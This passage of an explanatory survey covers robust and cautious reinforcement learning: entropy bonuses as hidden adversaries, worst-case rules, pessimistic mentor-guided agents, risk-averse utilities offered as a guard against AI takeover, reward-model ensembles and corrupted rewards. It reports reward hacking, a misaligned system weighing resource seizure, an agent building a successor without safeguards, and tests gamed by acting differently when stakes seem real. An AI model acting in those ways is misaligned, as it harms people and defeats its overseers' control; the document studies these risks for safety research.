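It is zero if the policy always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely (0.69 for a fair coin, with natural logarithms). The agent maximises the expected sum of r + T × H(π), where r is the reward at each step and the temperature T sets how much entropy is worth. For a single choice, the best policy is

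π(a) ∝ exp(r(a) / T)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The cook whose dishes have mean rewards of 5, 5 and 6 would, at T = 1, make the soup 58 per cent of the time and the steak and the fish 21 per cent each. This brings 5.58 on average, compared with 6 for always making soup. The cook therefore departs both from expected reward and from every fixed reward on the dishes.

The formula makes the probability of each choice proportional to the exponential of its reward, so it produces probability matching only if the reward is the logarithm of the payoff. The scale of the reward also matters. If the reward for every dish doubled, an ordinary maximiser would change nothing, but this cook would make soup 79 per cent of the time. The randomness does not depend on doubt. A cook who was certain that the rewards were 5, 5 and 6 would use the same mixture, and no amount of evidence about the customer's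 wishes would make it stop randomising.

Eysenbach and Levine are dissatisfied with the usual reasons for giving an agent a bonus for acting randomly. One is that randomness helps the agent explore, but ordinary reinforcement learning can also produce random policies, and many papers on the method test their trained agents with the randomness switched off. Another is that the bonus makes the learning problem smoother, but that doesn't explain why solving the altered problem should give a good answer to the original one.

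Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, derive nearly the same formula from limits on search. Their agent cannot examine every option, so it draws options at random and accepts each with probability exp((U − U\*) / T), where U is the option's utility and U\* the highest utility available. With the cook's three dishes and T = 1, it would accept soup whenever soup came up, and steak or fish 37 per cent of the time, which gives the 58–21–21 mixture after 1.7 draws on average. Lowering the temperature T improves the choices but lengthens the search. On this account the agent chooses at random only because its time is limited, and it would take the best option if it had time to examine them all. Ortega and colleagues add that a random search order prevents an opponent from hiding the good options at the end, as they could if the order were fixed.

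### A hidden goal and no memory

Eysenbach and Levine's first theorem concerns an agent that does not know which of several targets is the right one. It keeps trying with the same policy until it succeeds. They compare it to a doctor who tries treatments on a patient with an unknown illness and wants to keep the number of visits low.

Let p(i) be the probability that target i is right, and π(i) the probability that the agent tries it on any given attempt. If i is right, the agent needs 1/π(i) attempts on average. Over all the targets, the expected number is

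expected attempts = Σ p(i) / π(i)

At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one target to another must bring no gain, so p(i)/π(i)² has to be the same for every target. Hence

π(i) ∝ √p(i)

With two targets and p = (0.8, 0.2), the square roots of the probabilities are in the ratio two to one, so the agent should try the likelier target two-thirds of the time.

| Policy | Chance of trying the likelier target | Expected attempts |
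|---|---|---|
| Always the likelier target | 1 | Infinite |
| Exact matching | 0.8 | 2 |
| Square-root rule | 2/3 | 1.8 |
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 2 |

An agent that always tries the likelier target never finishes if the other one is right. This happens in one case in five, so the average number of attempts is infinite. Exact matching does no better than choosing uniformly at random. With n targets, every term of the sum equals 1 under matching, so the agent needs n attempts on average, whatever the probabilities, and uniform choice gives the same average. By the theorem, the best mixture is therefore flatter than the one that animals are supposed to use.

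Matching can be optimal when the number of attempts is limited. If the likelier target is correct with probability 0.8, and the agent has only two attempts and still cannot change its policy between them, its best chance of success is 84 per cent. It gets this by trying the likelier target with probability 0.8 on each attempt. The square-root rule gives 82 per cent, and always trying the likelier target gives 80 per cent. With a single attempt, the agent has no reason to randomise.

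To obtain the square-root rule from maximum-entropy learning, a designer has to set T to 1 and the reward for each target to ½ log p(i). A more natural reward, 1 for each hit, averages 0.8 for the likelier target and 0.2 for the other. With that reward, T = 1 happens to work almost as well, and the expected number of attempts is 1.80. At T = 0.1, the agent tries the less likely target only about once in 400 attempts, and the expected number rises to 82.

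Eysenbach and Levine concede that their proof does not tell a designer where to get the right reward. They argue that the method will still minimise the number of attempts for *some* belief about the target, and that this could explain its success in practice. But this would explain little, because any policy π that gives every target a chance is optimal for the belief p ∝ π². In their experiment, on ten problems with five targets each, the agent's policy approached the best possible one, but the experiment supplied the right reward, since the agent learned from noisy readings of ½ log p. For tasks with many steps, where a target may be a whole sequence of states and actions, the theorem also assumes that some policy can produce the required mixture of sequences exactly.

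A more basic condition is that the agent cannot learn from failure. If it can see that an attempt has failed and remember which target it tried, it should try the likelier target first and the other one second, which takes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 attempts on average. With five equally likely targets, an agent with memory needs 3 attempts on average and one without needs 5. An agent with memory avoids repeating failed attempts and has no need to choose at random, since its best plan is to try the targets in a fixed order, from most to least likely.

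Eysenbach and Levine call the ban on memory a strong assumption and defend it for settings where failing at one task reveals nothing about which task is the true one. That defence does not fit the two-target case, where one failure shows that the other target is the true one. A better example might be a patient who sees a different doctor every week, where the doctors share no notes and all follow the same guideline. If the guideline always recommended the treatment most likely to work, a patient with the rarer illness would never be cured, so it should have doctors choose at random.

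They also say that maximising expected utility cannot produce the agent's behaviour. That is true of a single attempt, where the mean reward favours the more likely target. Over the whole series, though, the agent minimises the expected number of attempts, which is the same as maximising expected reward when every attempt subtracts 1. The earlier proof about mean rewards does not apply here, because the number of attempts depends on which target is right. The agent is therefore an ordinary maximiser with a restricted choice of policies. Adding past failures to the state removes the restriction and gives the enlarged problem, in which the agent gains nothing by choosing at random.

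### An adversary who sets the reward

Memory can't replace randomness against an adversary. Suppose soup is off the menu and an adversary picks the customer's order after learning the cook's policy. A cook who always makes steak gets 0, because the adversary orders fish. A cook who tosses a fair coin to choose between steak and fish gets 5 on average whatever the order, as long as the adversary must choose it before the coin lands.

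Eysenbach and Levine's second theorem shows that the entropy bonus is equivalent to an adversary of this kind. It rests on a fact about entropy. For any probability distribution q over the actions, the average of −log q(a) under the policy π is

E[−log q(a)] = H(π) + KL(π, q)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π is from q. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. Entropy is therefore the lowest value that the left side can take:

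H(π) = min over q of E[−log q(a)]

Adding the expected reward to both sides, with T = 1, gives

E[r(a)] + H(π) = min over q of E[r(a) − log q(a)]

The left side is what the maximum-entropy agent maximises. The right side is the agent's expected reward when an adversary replaces r with the worst reward of the form r − log q. So the agent maximises its worst-case expected reward over this set, although nobody gave it a list of candidate rewards. Tasks with many steps work the same way, with a separate q for each state.

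Eysenbach and Levine illustrate this with two actions whose rewards are 2 and 1. The maximum-entropy policy takes the better action 73 per cent of the time. The adversary lowers the agent's expected reward the most by setting q equal to the policy. The rewards then become 2 − log 0.73 and 1 − log 0.27, so the agent gets 2.31 whichever action it takes. If the agent always took the better action, the adversary could put all of q on that action and limit the agent's reward to 2.

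But the adversary in this model can only add to the reward. A probability is at most 1, so −log q is never negative, and every reward in the set is at least as high as the original for every action. The set doesn't even include the original reward, r, and Eysenbach and Levine note that each reward in it is "easier" than r. If the true rewards were 0 and 1, the agent would average 0.27, and the theorem would have given it no guarantee. Eysenbach and Levine also found that raising the temperature makes the set smaller, although one would expect a more random policy to offer more protection.

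### Which rewards the policy protects against

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, remove these oddities by measuring randomness differently. Instead of paying the agent for entropy, they charge it T × KL(π, π₀) for straying from a reference policy π₀. When π₀ gives all n actions the same chance, the two objectives differ only by the constant T × log n, so the best policy is the same. The set of rewards is not. If Δ(a) is the amount by which the adversary cuts the reward for action a (negative for a raise), its limit is now

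Σ π₀(a) × exp(Δ(a) / T) ≤ 1

The adversary can leave the reward unchanged, or it can lower the reward for some actions if it raises the reward for others. In the two-action example, the worst it can do is lower the better action's reward by 0.38 and raise the other's by 0.62, so that both give 1.62. An agent that always took the better action could get as little as 1.31. Compared with that agent, one that randomises gets 0.27 less under the original reward but 0.31 more in the worst case.

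The two actions give the same reward because the adversary has chosen the worst case. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that the worst-case reward makes the agent indifferent between all the actions its best policy uses, as in a mixed-strategy equilibrium of a game. They also show that a higher temperature widens the set of rewards the adversary can choose from. In their grid world, the agent gains 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping in water. One square from the goal, the imagined adversary lowers the reward for moving towards the goal and raises the reward for moving towards the water. At a low temperature, the adversary can change these rewards only slightly, so the agent hardly randomises.

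The limit still excludes many reward functions. With two actions and a reference policy that picks each equally often, the adversary cannot lower either action's reward by as much as 0.69T, however much it raises the other's. It also cannot lower the average reward under the reference policy, so it cannot choose a reward function that is lower than the original for every action.

Suppose the cook, unsure of the true reward, applies the entropy bonus to the mean rewards of 5, 5 and 6. Moving from these to R2 lowers the steak's reward by 5, raises the fish's by 5 and leaves the soup's unchanged. The sum in Brekelmans and colleagues' limit is then above 1 at every temperature, and moving to R1 gives the same result. A reference policy that favours some dishes cannot bring both R1 and R2 within the limit if it gives every dish a nonzero probability. Randomising around the mean reward therefore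 gives no guarantee of this kind against the rewards the cook was unsure about.

To get such protection, a designer has to start from the candidates and look for a suitable reward to feed to the method. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that one always exists. If π\* is the best worst-case policy, the reward log π\* makes the method reproduce it, but this requires knowing π\* already. Their practical alternative is to search for a reward r\* low enough to satisfy

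Σ exp(r\*(a) − R(a)) ≤ 1

for every candidate R, so that all the candidates fall inside the set of r\* plus bonuses. They tried this on ten problems with five actions and five candidate rewards each. On a scale where 1 is the best possible worst case, it scored 0.91. Choosing at random scored 0.60, and choosing the action with the highest minimum scored 0.56.

Sets of rewards can also contain a lot of duplication. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, for any function Φ of the state, never changes how a reward ranks policies. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the usual sets are full of rewards that differ only in this way, and that an adversary learning from noisy estimates can waste effort moving among them. They keep one reward from each group of duplicates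 and prove that this leaves every policy's worst case unchanged. In their experiments, agents trained this way earned more and learned faster than those trained with other robust methods.

The proof requires Φ to be zero at the start, so that the added terms leave every policy's total return unchanged. The introductory example shows why this matters. Two actions each pay between 0 and 1, and only the difference between the payments affects how a reward ranks policies. Every policy has a worst case of 0, because both actions might pay 0. If each family of rewards with the same difference is represented by the reward under which the second action pays 0, the best worst-case policy is always to take the second action. If it is represented by the reward whose two payments average 0, the best worst-case policy is to choose between the actions by flipping a fair coin. Adding a constant to one candidate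 reward does not change which policy is best under that reward, but it can change which candidate is the worst case, and therefore how much the agent randomises.

### When the surroundings change

Robot builders worry at least as much about a changed environment as about a wrong reward. Eysenbach and Levine extended their result to an adversary that alters the transition probabilities, but with a weaker guarantee. Maximum-entropy learning then maximises only a lower bound on worst-case performance, and only if the designer trains it on a pessimistic reward. This reward combines the logarithm of the real reward, which must be positive, with a bonus for states where the outcome of an action is uncertain. Computing the bonus generally requires knowing the transition probabilities.

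In their simulated robot experiments, one robot learned to push a puck to a goal on an open table, and the experimenters then put an obstacle in the way. The ordinary agent had learned a single route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy agent had learned many routes and often got round it. In another task, the robot had to put a peg in a hole, and a search procedure looked for the most harmful way to move the hole. Both agents coped with small displacements, only the maximum-entropy agent coped with 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither coped with more. When the experimenters knocked the puck aside partway through an episode, only the agent with the largest entropy bonus withstood the bigger knocks.

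Adding plain noise to the ordinary agent worked less well. In a navigation task, the noise got the agent past a new obstacle but also sent it into areas with a heavy penalty, while the maximum-entropy agent moved precisely near those areas and randomised its movements elsewhere.

This is good evidence that learning several ways to do a task helps when one of them fails, but weaker evidence for the theorem. The theorem's measure of change becomes infinite when a previously possible movement becomes impossible, so the theorem doesn't cover solid obstacles. A further test, on changed rewards, scored each agent by r − log π, which is almost exactly what the maximum-entropy agent had learned to maximise.

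Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that randomising over actions usually spreads an agent's behaviour around one main route, which a large enough obstacle can still block. They instead reward the agent for visiting many different states. In the corresponding game, the adversary sets its changes according to how often the agent visits each state, rather than how it chooses actions there. This method protects better against large local changes such as obstacles, but its advantage depends more heavily on having enough trial runs to estimate those visit frequencies.

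Ashlag and colleagues also prove that no bonus of this type can exactly reproduce an adversary that changes the transitions. If the reward is zero everywhere, the return is zero however the transitions change, so a bonus that depends only on the policy and the original transitions would have to be zero for every reward. This argument doesn't apply to an adversary that changes rewards, because such an adversary can alter a reward of zero.

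Randomness can even be a hazard, since a maximum-entropy agent gives every action some chance of being chosen. If a safe action has a reward of 1 and a harmful one has a reward of −5, an agent at temperature T = 1 takes the harmful action about once in 400 choices. In 1,000 such choices, it has a 92 per cent chance of taking it at least once. Ashlag and colleagues prove that entropy bonuses can worsen an agent's bad outcomes by an arbitrarily large amount. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) suggests using the bonus during planning and then following only the most likely path. When some states are off limits, that path stays away from them, which makes it robust to noise in the agent's actions, to a degree controlled by the temperature.

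## Caution: worst-case rules, pessimistic beliefs and risk aversion

Suppose R1 has probability 0.9 and the cook makes soup anyway, giving up an expected 9 for a certain 6. The cook may be following a rule that ignores the odds. Or the cook may maximise expected reward but suspect that steak could go badly in some way that neither R1 nor R2 describes. Or the step from 0 to 6 may matter more to the cook than the step from 6 to 10. The choice is the same in each case, but different things would change it. A cook who ignores the odds will keep making soup even if R1 becomes more likely. A suspicious cook will switch to steak after enough good experience with it, and a cook who cares most about the first few units will switch once R1 is likely enough.

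### Worst-case rules and regret

The worst-case rule chooses the policy whose lowest expected return over the candidate rewards is highest. Minimax regret compares each policy with the best that was possible. The regret of a policy π under a reward R is

regret(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R)

where V\*(R) is the highest return obtainable under R. The rule chooses the policy whose largest regret over the candidates is smallest.

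| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay under R1 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Pay under R2 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Lowest pay | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Largest regret | 10 | 10 | 4 |

When R1 has probability 0.9, maximising expected reward selects A, as before, but these two rules select C whatever R1's probability. Randomising doesn't help here, because no mixture of the dishes gives more than 6 under both candidates.

The worst-case rule and minimax regret agree in this example because the best dish pays 10 under either reward. Suppose the customer described by R2 also leaves a tip of 10 whatever the cook makes. Steak then pays 10 in both cases, and the worst-case rule switches to steak, although the tip is no reason to cook anything different. The tip doesn't affect the choice under minimax regret, because it raises the best possible pay and the actual pay equally. But that choice does depend on the scale of each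 candidate reward. If every payment under R2 doubles, minimax regret tells the cook to make fish two times in seven and soup otherwise.

If a policy's lowest return across the candidates is v, it also gets at least v when the true reward is a weighted average of them. This guarantee doesn't extend to other rewards, which is a reason to make the list of candidates long. But a long list can make the agent do nothing. Suppose we add a candidate R3 under which cooking anything gives a reward of −100, and let the cook close the kitchen for a reward of 0 under all three candidates. The cook then closes the kitchen under the worst-case rule, and about nine times in ten under minimax regret, however improbable R3 is.

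### Leaving out the least likely worlds

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their own agent considers only the most probable of its world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow its actions. It adds models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β, then chooses the policy with the best worst case among those models. A cook who gives R1 a probability of 0.9 and R2 a probability of 0.1 would consider only R1 and make steak if β = 0.85, but would also consider R2 and make soup if β = 0.95.

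An agent like this avoids anything new, so it would learn little on its own. It can therefore let a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe, choose its next action. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and uses them to calculate the value the mentor would achieve. The mentor acts if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the chance of calling on the mentor falls to zero.

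Their safety theorem covers any event E that has not happened yet. Let μ be the true world, and let μ_E be a world that is identical until E happens and then pays nothing for ever. Before E happens, no observation can tell the two apart. While μ_E is among the worlds the agent considers, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or calls on the mentor. The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

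(1 − β) / w(μ_E)

where w(μ_E) is the prior probability of μ_E. The designers don't have to define E, as long as some program could detect it within set limits of time and memory. But if μ_E has a prior probability of one in a million, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires β to be at least 0.99999999. The agent must then consider almost every world it can imagine, much like the cook with R3 on the list. It is also too expensive to compute unless the world-models are very simple.

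### The Golden Handcuffs agent

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets similar protection from an agent that maximises ordinary expected reward most of the time. The agent's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it expects familiar behaviour to keep earning them, so it has little to gain from trying a new scheme and might lose a great deal.

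Suppose L is 999 and familiar work earns 0.9 per step. A new scheme would earn 1 per step if it works and −999 per step forever if it fails. On a scale where a steady reward of 1 has value 1, the scheme is worth 1 − 1000q, where q is the probability of failure. The agent turns it down if q is above one in ten thousand.

A mentor takes over in two situations. The first is when the agent estimates that the value of its best policy is −1 or lower. With L = 999, this happens at the latest when the agent assigns a 1 in 500 chance to immediate and permanent ruin. The second is exploration, which starts at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and has the agent follow a randomly chosen mentor for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. Both handovers are fixed rules that override the maximiser, while the rest of the agent's caution comes from its beliefs.

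The capability theorem compares the agent with its mentors. For any ε above zero, let N(T) be the number of the first T steps from which some mentor would do better than the agent by at least ε, leaving out mentors that the agent almost never picks. Then

E[N(T)] / T^(2/3 + ε) → 0 as T grows

so these steps become a vanishing share of the total. The mentors also take over less and less often.

The safety theorem concerns events that a program can recognise. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell whether E has just occurred. There is a constant C such that if

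L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

the maximising part of the agent never causes E before a mentor has done so. The reasoning resembles Cohen and Hutter's. The prior includes worlds that match everything seen so far and pay −L for ever once E happens. The shorter the program for E, the more probable these worlds are, and a large enough L brings the agent's estimate of its value below −1. The protection weakens as E becomes familiar, so after mentors have caused E many times, the agent may cause it too.

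This theorem holds with certainty, while Cohen and Hutter's result holds with a high probability that depends on how complicated the true world is. Their agent also has only one mentor, and they don't prove how fast it catches up with the mentor.

Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L required, and the performance bound grows at least with the square of L. Even with L = 999, the bound on the agent's total squared shortfall exceeds the maximum possible (1 per step) until T passes 2 × 10²⁰. An actual agent might learn much faster than the bound guarantees, but Ebtekar and Cohen have not tested one, and the agent as defined is not computable. With γ = 0.99, the exploration schedule also leaves mentors in control about 70 per cent of the time around the millionth step and about 4 per cent around the trillionth.

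Both safety theorems assume that mentors never cause the disaster themselves, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between "heads", which gives a reward of 1, and "tails", which gives 1/2. The agent learns to prefer heads. An observer who is at first unsure whether the choices are biased will eventually be 99 per cent certain that they are. This would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice, so when β is close to 1, the safety theorem implies that the mentor probably makes the final choice that convinces the observer. A mentor who is safe when acting alone can therefore take the last step towards an outcome that the agent's earlier actions have almost brought about. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that every mentor inherits the results of others' actions.

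The agent also cannot tell good novelty from bad. If a task demands more skill than any mentor has, the first success would be unprecedented, so the agent may avoid it. That would rule out much of what people want advanced AI for. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent could build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who took over later might be unable to stop it.

### Valuing outcomes under ignorance

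An agent may also have no probabilities for part of what could happen. Some of the programs an idealised agent uses as hypotheses stop making predictions after a while, so the probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. Researchers commonly treat the missing probability as a chance of death, after which the agent gets no more reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, suggest treating it as total ignorance about what comes next.

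They then value a policy with the Choquet integral. For pay that is never negative, it is

value = ∫ ν(pay ≥ b) db, for b from 0 upwards

where ν(pay ≥ b) is the probability that the agent has definitely assigned to getting at least b. Suppose the cook assigns 0.55 to R1 and 0.2 to R2, and doesn't know what to do with the other 0.25. Steak pays 10 only under R1, so its value is 0.55 × 10 = 5.5. Soup pays 6 under either reward, so its value is 6 and the cook makes soup. A cook who instead scaled the two probabilities up to 0.73 and 0.27 would make steak.

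The Choquet value is the lowest expected payoff over all the ways of sharing out the unassigned probability. If all the probability is already assigned, it is the ordinary expected value. If the cook has assigned no probability to either reward, it is the lowest payoff, as in the worst-case rule.

The result also depends on the lowest reward the agent thinks possible. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the agent receives it. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^(−t). If no reward follows the end, always acting safely has a value of 1 and always taking the risk has a value of 2/3. But the only rewards in this environment are 1 and 2. If the agent doesn't know what follows the end and assumes the lower of these rewards, the risky policy has a value of 4/3 and becomes the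 better choice.

In the Golden Handcuffs agent, −L sets this lower limit. Ebtekar and Cohen note that they could instead have kept all predicted rewards between 0 and 1 and counted each missing prediction as −L, which would be another use of the Choquet integral. Wyeth and Hutter caution that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

### Diminishing returns

An agent can be cautious without pessimistic beliefs or a special decision rule, if each further unit of something is worth less to it than the last. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value money and computing power in this way, with the utility function

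u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the system's wealth and α measures its aversion to risk. With α = 0.01 per dollar, an even chance of $100 is worth about $38 to the system, so it prefers a certain $40.

The proposal is a safeguard against systems that turn out to have goals their developers did not intend. Suppose such a system thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of seizing all the world's resources. If it valued resources in proportion to their amount, people would have to offer it more than half of everything to win its cooperation. But u never rises above 1, so the attempt is worth at most 0.5. If the system thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will honour an offer of x dollars, the offer has to satisfy

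0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which is true from about $393 upwards. If it trusted people with probability 0.9, $81 would be enough. If it thought takeover more likely than payment, no sum would be.

This system still maximises expected utility, because it ranks gambles by the average of u. If the state includes its wealth and the reward at each step is the increase in u, the system is an ordinary reward maximiser. It may also be completely certain of its goal. Forethought argues that the system would therefore have no obvious grounds for reasoning itself out of its caution, even though it seems odd to prefer a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the universe.

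A cook with a similar utility takes the odds into account. If a reward of x has utility 1 − e^(−0.4x), the expected utility of soup is 0.91. The expected utility of steak is 0.88 when R1 has probability 0.9, so the cook chooses soup, but it would choose steak if that probability were above about 0.93.

More risk aversion isn't always safer. Suppose the system can either steal, with a 99 per cent chance of getting $10, or cooperate, with a 51 per cent chance of getting $394. It cooperates when α = 0.01 but steals when α is above about 0.07. Aversion to catastrophe is also a problem if the system cares directly about human welfare. It might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good, because of a tiny added risk of a hellish future. It might also try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. Forethought therefore advises developers not to combine this utility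 function with the unconstrained pursuit of welfare.

The hardest question is whether a system trained to be cautious with small gambles would stay cautious with much larger ones. Trainers can offer gambles for hundreds of dollars but not a real chance to take over the world. Forethought suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing with prizes of up to $100,000. It reports that in initial experiments on language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. That is encouraging, but a system that answers cautiously in a test may act differently when it believes the opportunity is real.

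### Ensembles of reward models

Developers already use cautious rules when they train language models on human feedback. They first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The language model may learn to give answers that the reward model overrates. One defence is to train an ensemble of several reward models and treat them as candidate rewards.

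*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the ensemble members' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. A single member that overrates an answer can pull the mean up, so taking the mean is not cautious. The lowest score protects against this as long as at least one member does not overrate the answer.

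Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

score = −β × log E[e^(−r/β)]

Here r is the uncertain reward, and β is a positive number unrelated to Cohen and Hutter's β. The formula approaches the mean of r as β grows, and the lowest value of r as β approaches zero. If r follows a bell curve, the formula subtracts the variance divided by 2β from the mean. Hahami and colleagues derive it from an adversary who can shift probability towards low rewards but is penalised for doing so. The formula also gives the certain amount that an agent with Forethought's utility function would accept in place of the gamble, if α = 1/β. A worst-case rule and a concave utility can therefore give an answer the same score.

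Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 10 and the other two give it 0, so the mean is 8. With β = 1, the formula gives 1.6, but the variance rule gives −0.9, lower than any of the ten scores. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error at 71 per cent with five models.

They also show that uncertainty need not lead to caution. Starting from a Bayesian model of optimal behaviour instead of an adversary gives the same formula with both signs reversed, which raises the scores of uncertain answers.

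According to Hahami and colleagues, Coste and colleagues found that the two cautious rules reduced exploitation of reward models. Eisenstein and others reached similar conclusions, but also found that members of an ensemble can share faults. They found too that taking the lowest score can do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are alike. If each of five models independently overrated a certain kind of bad answer one time in five, all five would do so only once in 3,125 cases. But if they had learned the mistake from the same human raters, all five might do so almost one time in five, and taking the lowest score would give hardly any protection.

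Training and running several models takes extra memory and computation, which encourages developers to make the models more alike. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) avoids an ensemble for this reason and proposes estimating uncertainty from a single reward model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) keeps the ensemble, but its members share most of their network and differ only in a final layer. The paper cites earlier work by Gleave and Irving, in which such an ensemble estimated its own uncertainty much better, though this was only weakly connected with performance on summarising text.

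A separate measure of uncertainty has to meet a similar condition. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty for unusual answers when selecting the best of several. This works if the penalty is small for typical answers and large for atypical ones. The penalty would therefore miss a mistake that is common in typical answers.

Caution at one stage of training may not carry over to the next. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a language model on human preferences, each with a different penalty for straying from the model's original behaviour. They then trained each version further, using the average score of three reward models as the reward, and compared that score with the version's accuracy on school mathematics problems. Their measure of how much each version exploited the reward models rose with the penalty, from 31 to 43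 to 146.

This is weak evidence. Three results would fall in that order by chance one time in six, so the reported significance level below 0.05 cannot be right. The measure counts only the moments when the score had risen proportionally more than accuracy, but for most of the training accuracy had risen more. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the effect to a loss of variety in the more cautious versions, but the three versions were almost equally varied before the second stage.

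### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports a much larger benefit from caution. The agent keeps five separate estimates of each action's value and also receives ratings from three simulated annotators. With the settings in the experiments, it ranks actions by

score = mean value / (1 + σ_m + σ_h)

where σ_m measures how much the five estimates disagree and σ_h how much the annotators do. This is cautious only when the mean value is positive. An action with a mean value of −4 and a total disagreement of 1 scores −2, so the agent would prefer it to a certain −3.

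In the main experiment, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal that gives a reward of 10, and loses 0.1 per step. Trap squares give a reward of 4 on each visit, although the hidden true reward penalises them. On the 10 × 10 grid, a standard learning agent, DQN, visited traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes. Three other established methods did no better. The new agent visited traps 274 times, 93.6 per cent fewer, but its average reward was 1.23, compared with 166 for DQN. Training also took two to three times as much computation.

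Singha describes the low reward as the intended result of avoiding the traps, but an agent that avoided them and went straight to the goal would earn more than 8. On the smallest grid, the new agent's true return was −4.0, exactly what it would get by wandering for all 40 steps without reaching the goal. Its observed return there was 9.1, about what it would get by taking the direct route. The paper gives the gap between these two returns as 3.2, when it should be 13.1. For the 10 × 10 grid, it reports 274 trap visits in one place and 10 in another. These inconsistencies leave open whether the agent learned to reach the goal or gave up on both the goal and the traps.

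The experiment also made the traps easy to identify as uncertain, because one of the simulated annotators gave ratings five times as noisy there as elsewhere. When Singha removed the annotators' disagreement from the formula, the agent made about 4 trap visits on the smallest grid, compared with almost none for the full method and 16 for ordinary learning. Disagreement among the value estimates therefore gave some protection, but the experiment did not test the more dangerous case in which all the annotators confidently approve of the trap.

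## Optimising less hard when the reward cannot be trusted

In Singha's experiment, the annotators' ratings were noisy on the trap squares, so the agent had a sign that something was wrong there. Another agent may have only a single proxy reward, a stand-in for what its designers want, and know that the proxy is probably wrong somewhere but not where. It has no candidate rewards to compare and no disagreement to penalise, but it can still optimise the proxy less hard.

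### Corrupted rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) give each state two rewards between 0 and 1. The true reward is what the designers care about, but the agent sees only the observed reward, which a *corruption function* computes from the state and the true reward. In one boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which gave it a high score even though it lost every race. The observed reward on that loop was high, and the true reward was 0.

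Everitt and colleagues define a policy's regret as how much less true reward it gets than a policy that knows which world it is in. In their no-free-lunch theorem, they prove that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world with a twin. In the twin, every true reward r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption function reverses the change, so the agent observes exactly the same rewards and behaves in the same way. Over t steps, if its true return is G in one world, it is t − G in the other. Now take the world with the widest gap between the best possible return b and the worst possible return w. The best possible return in its twin is t − w, so the agent's regrets are

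in the world: b − G

in its twin: (t − w) − (t − G) = G − w

These two amounts add up to b − w, the most that any policy can lose, so one of them is at least half of that. Suppose a house robot observes its maximum reward in the shower, where water short-circuits its sensor. It cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the lower one for baking cakes.

To avoid the theorem's result, designers have to limit the corruption. Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are safe, such as those inside the laboratory, and that at most m of the remaining, suspect states are corrupt. They also consider easy environments, in which the agent can reach and stay in any state. High rewards are common in these environments, with at least half of the suspect states having a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth having 0.9 or more, and so on.

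Maximisers can fail even when few states can be corrupt. In some problems with 100 suspect states, of which at most two are corrupt, an agent that maximises observed reward loses 0.99 per step in the long run. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence, and maximises expected true reward, can lose just as much. It cannot find out which states are corrupt, so it settles on the observed value it considers most promising, and in some possible world the corrupt state shows that value. This is a worst-case result. Such an agent could still do well on average with an accurate prior, but its designers would have to know how rewards go wrong to supply one.

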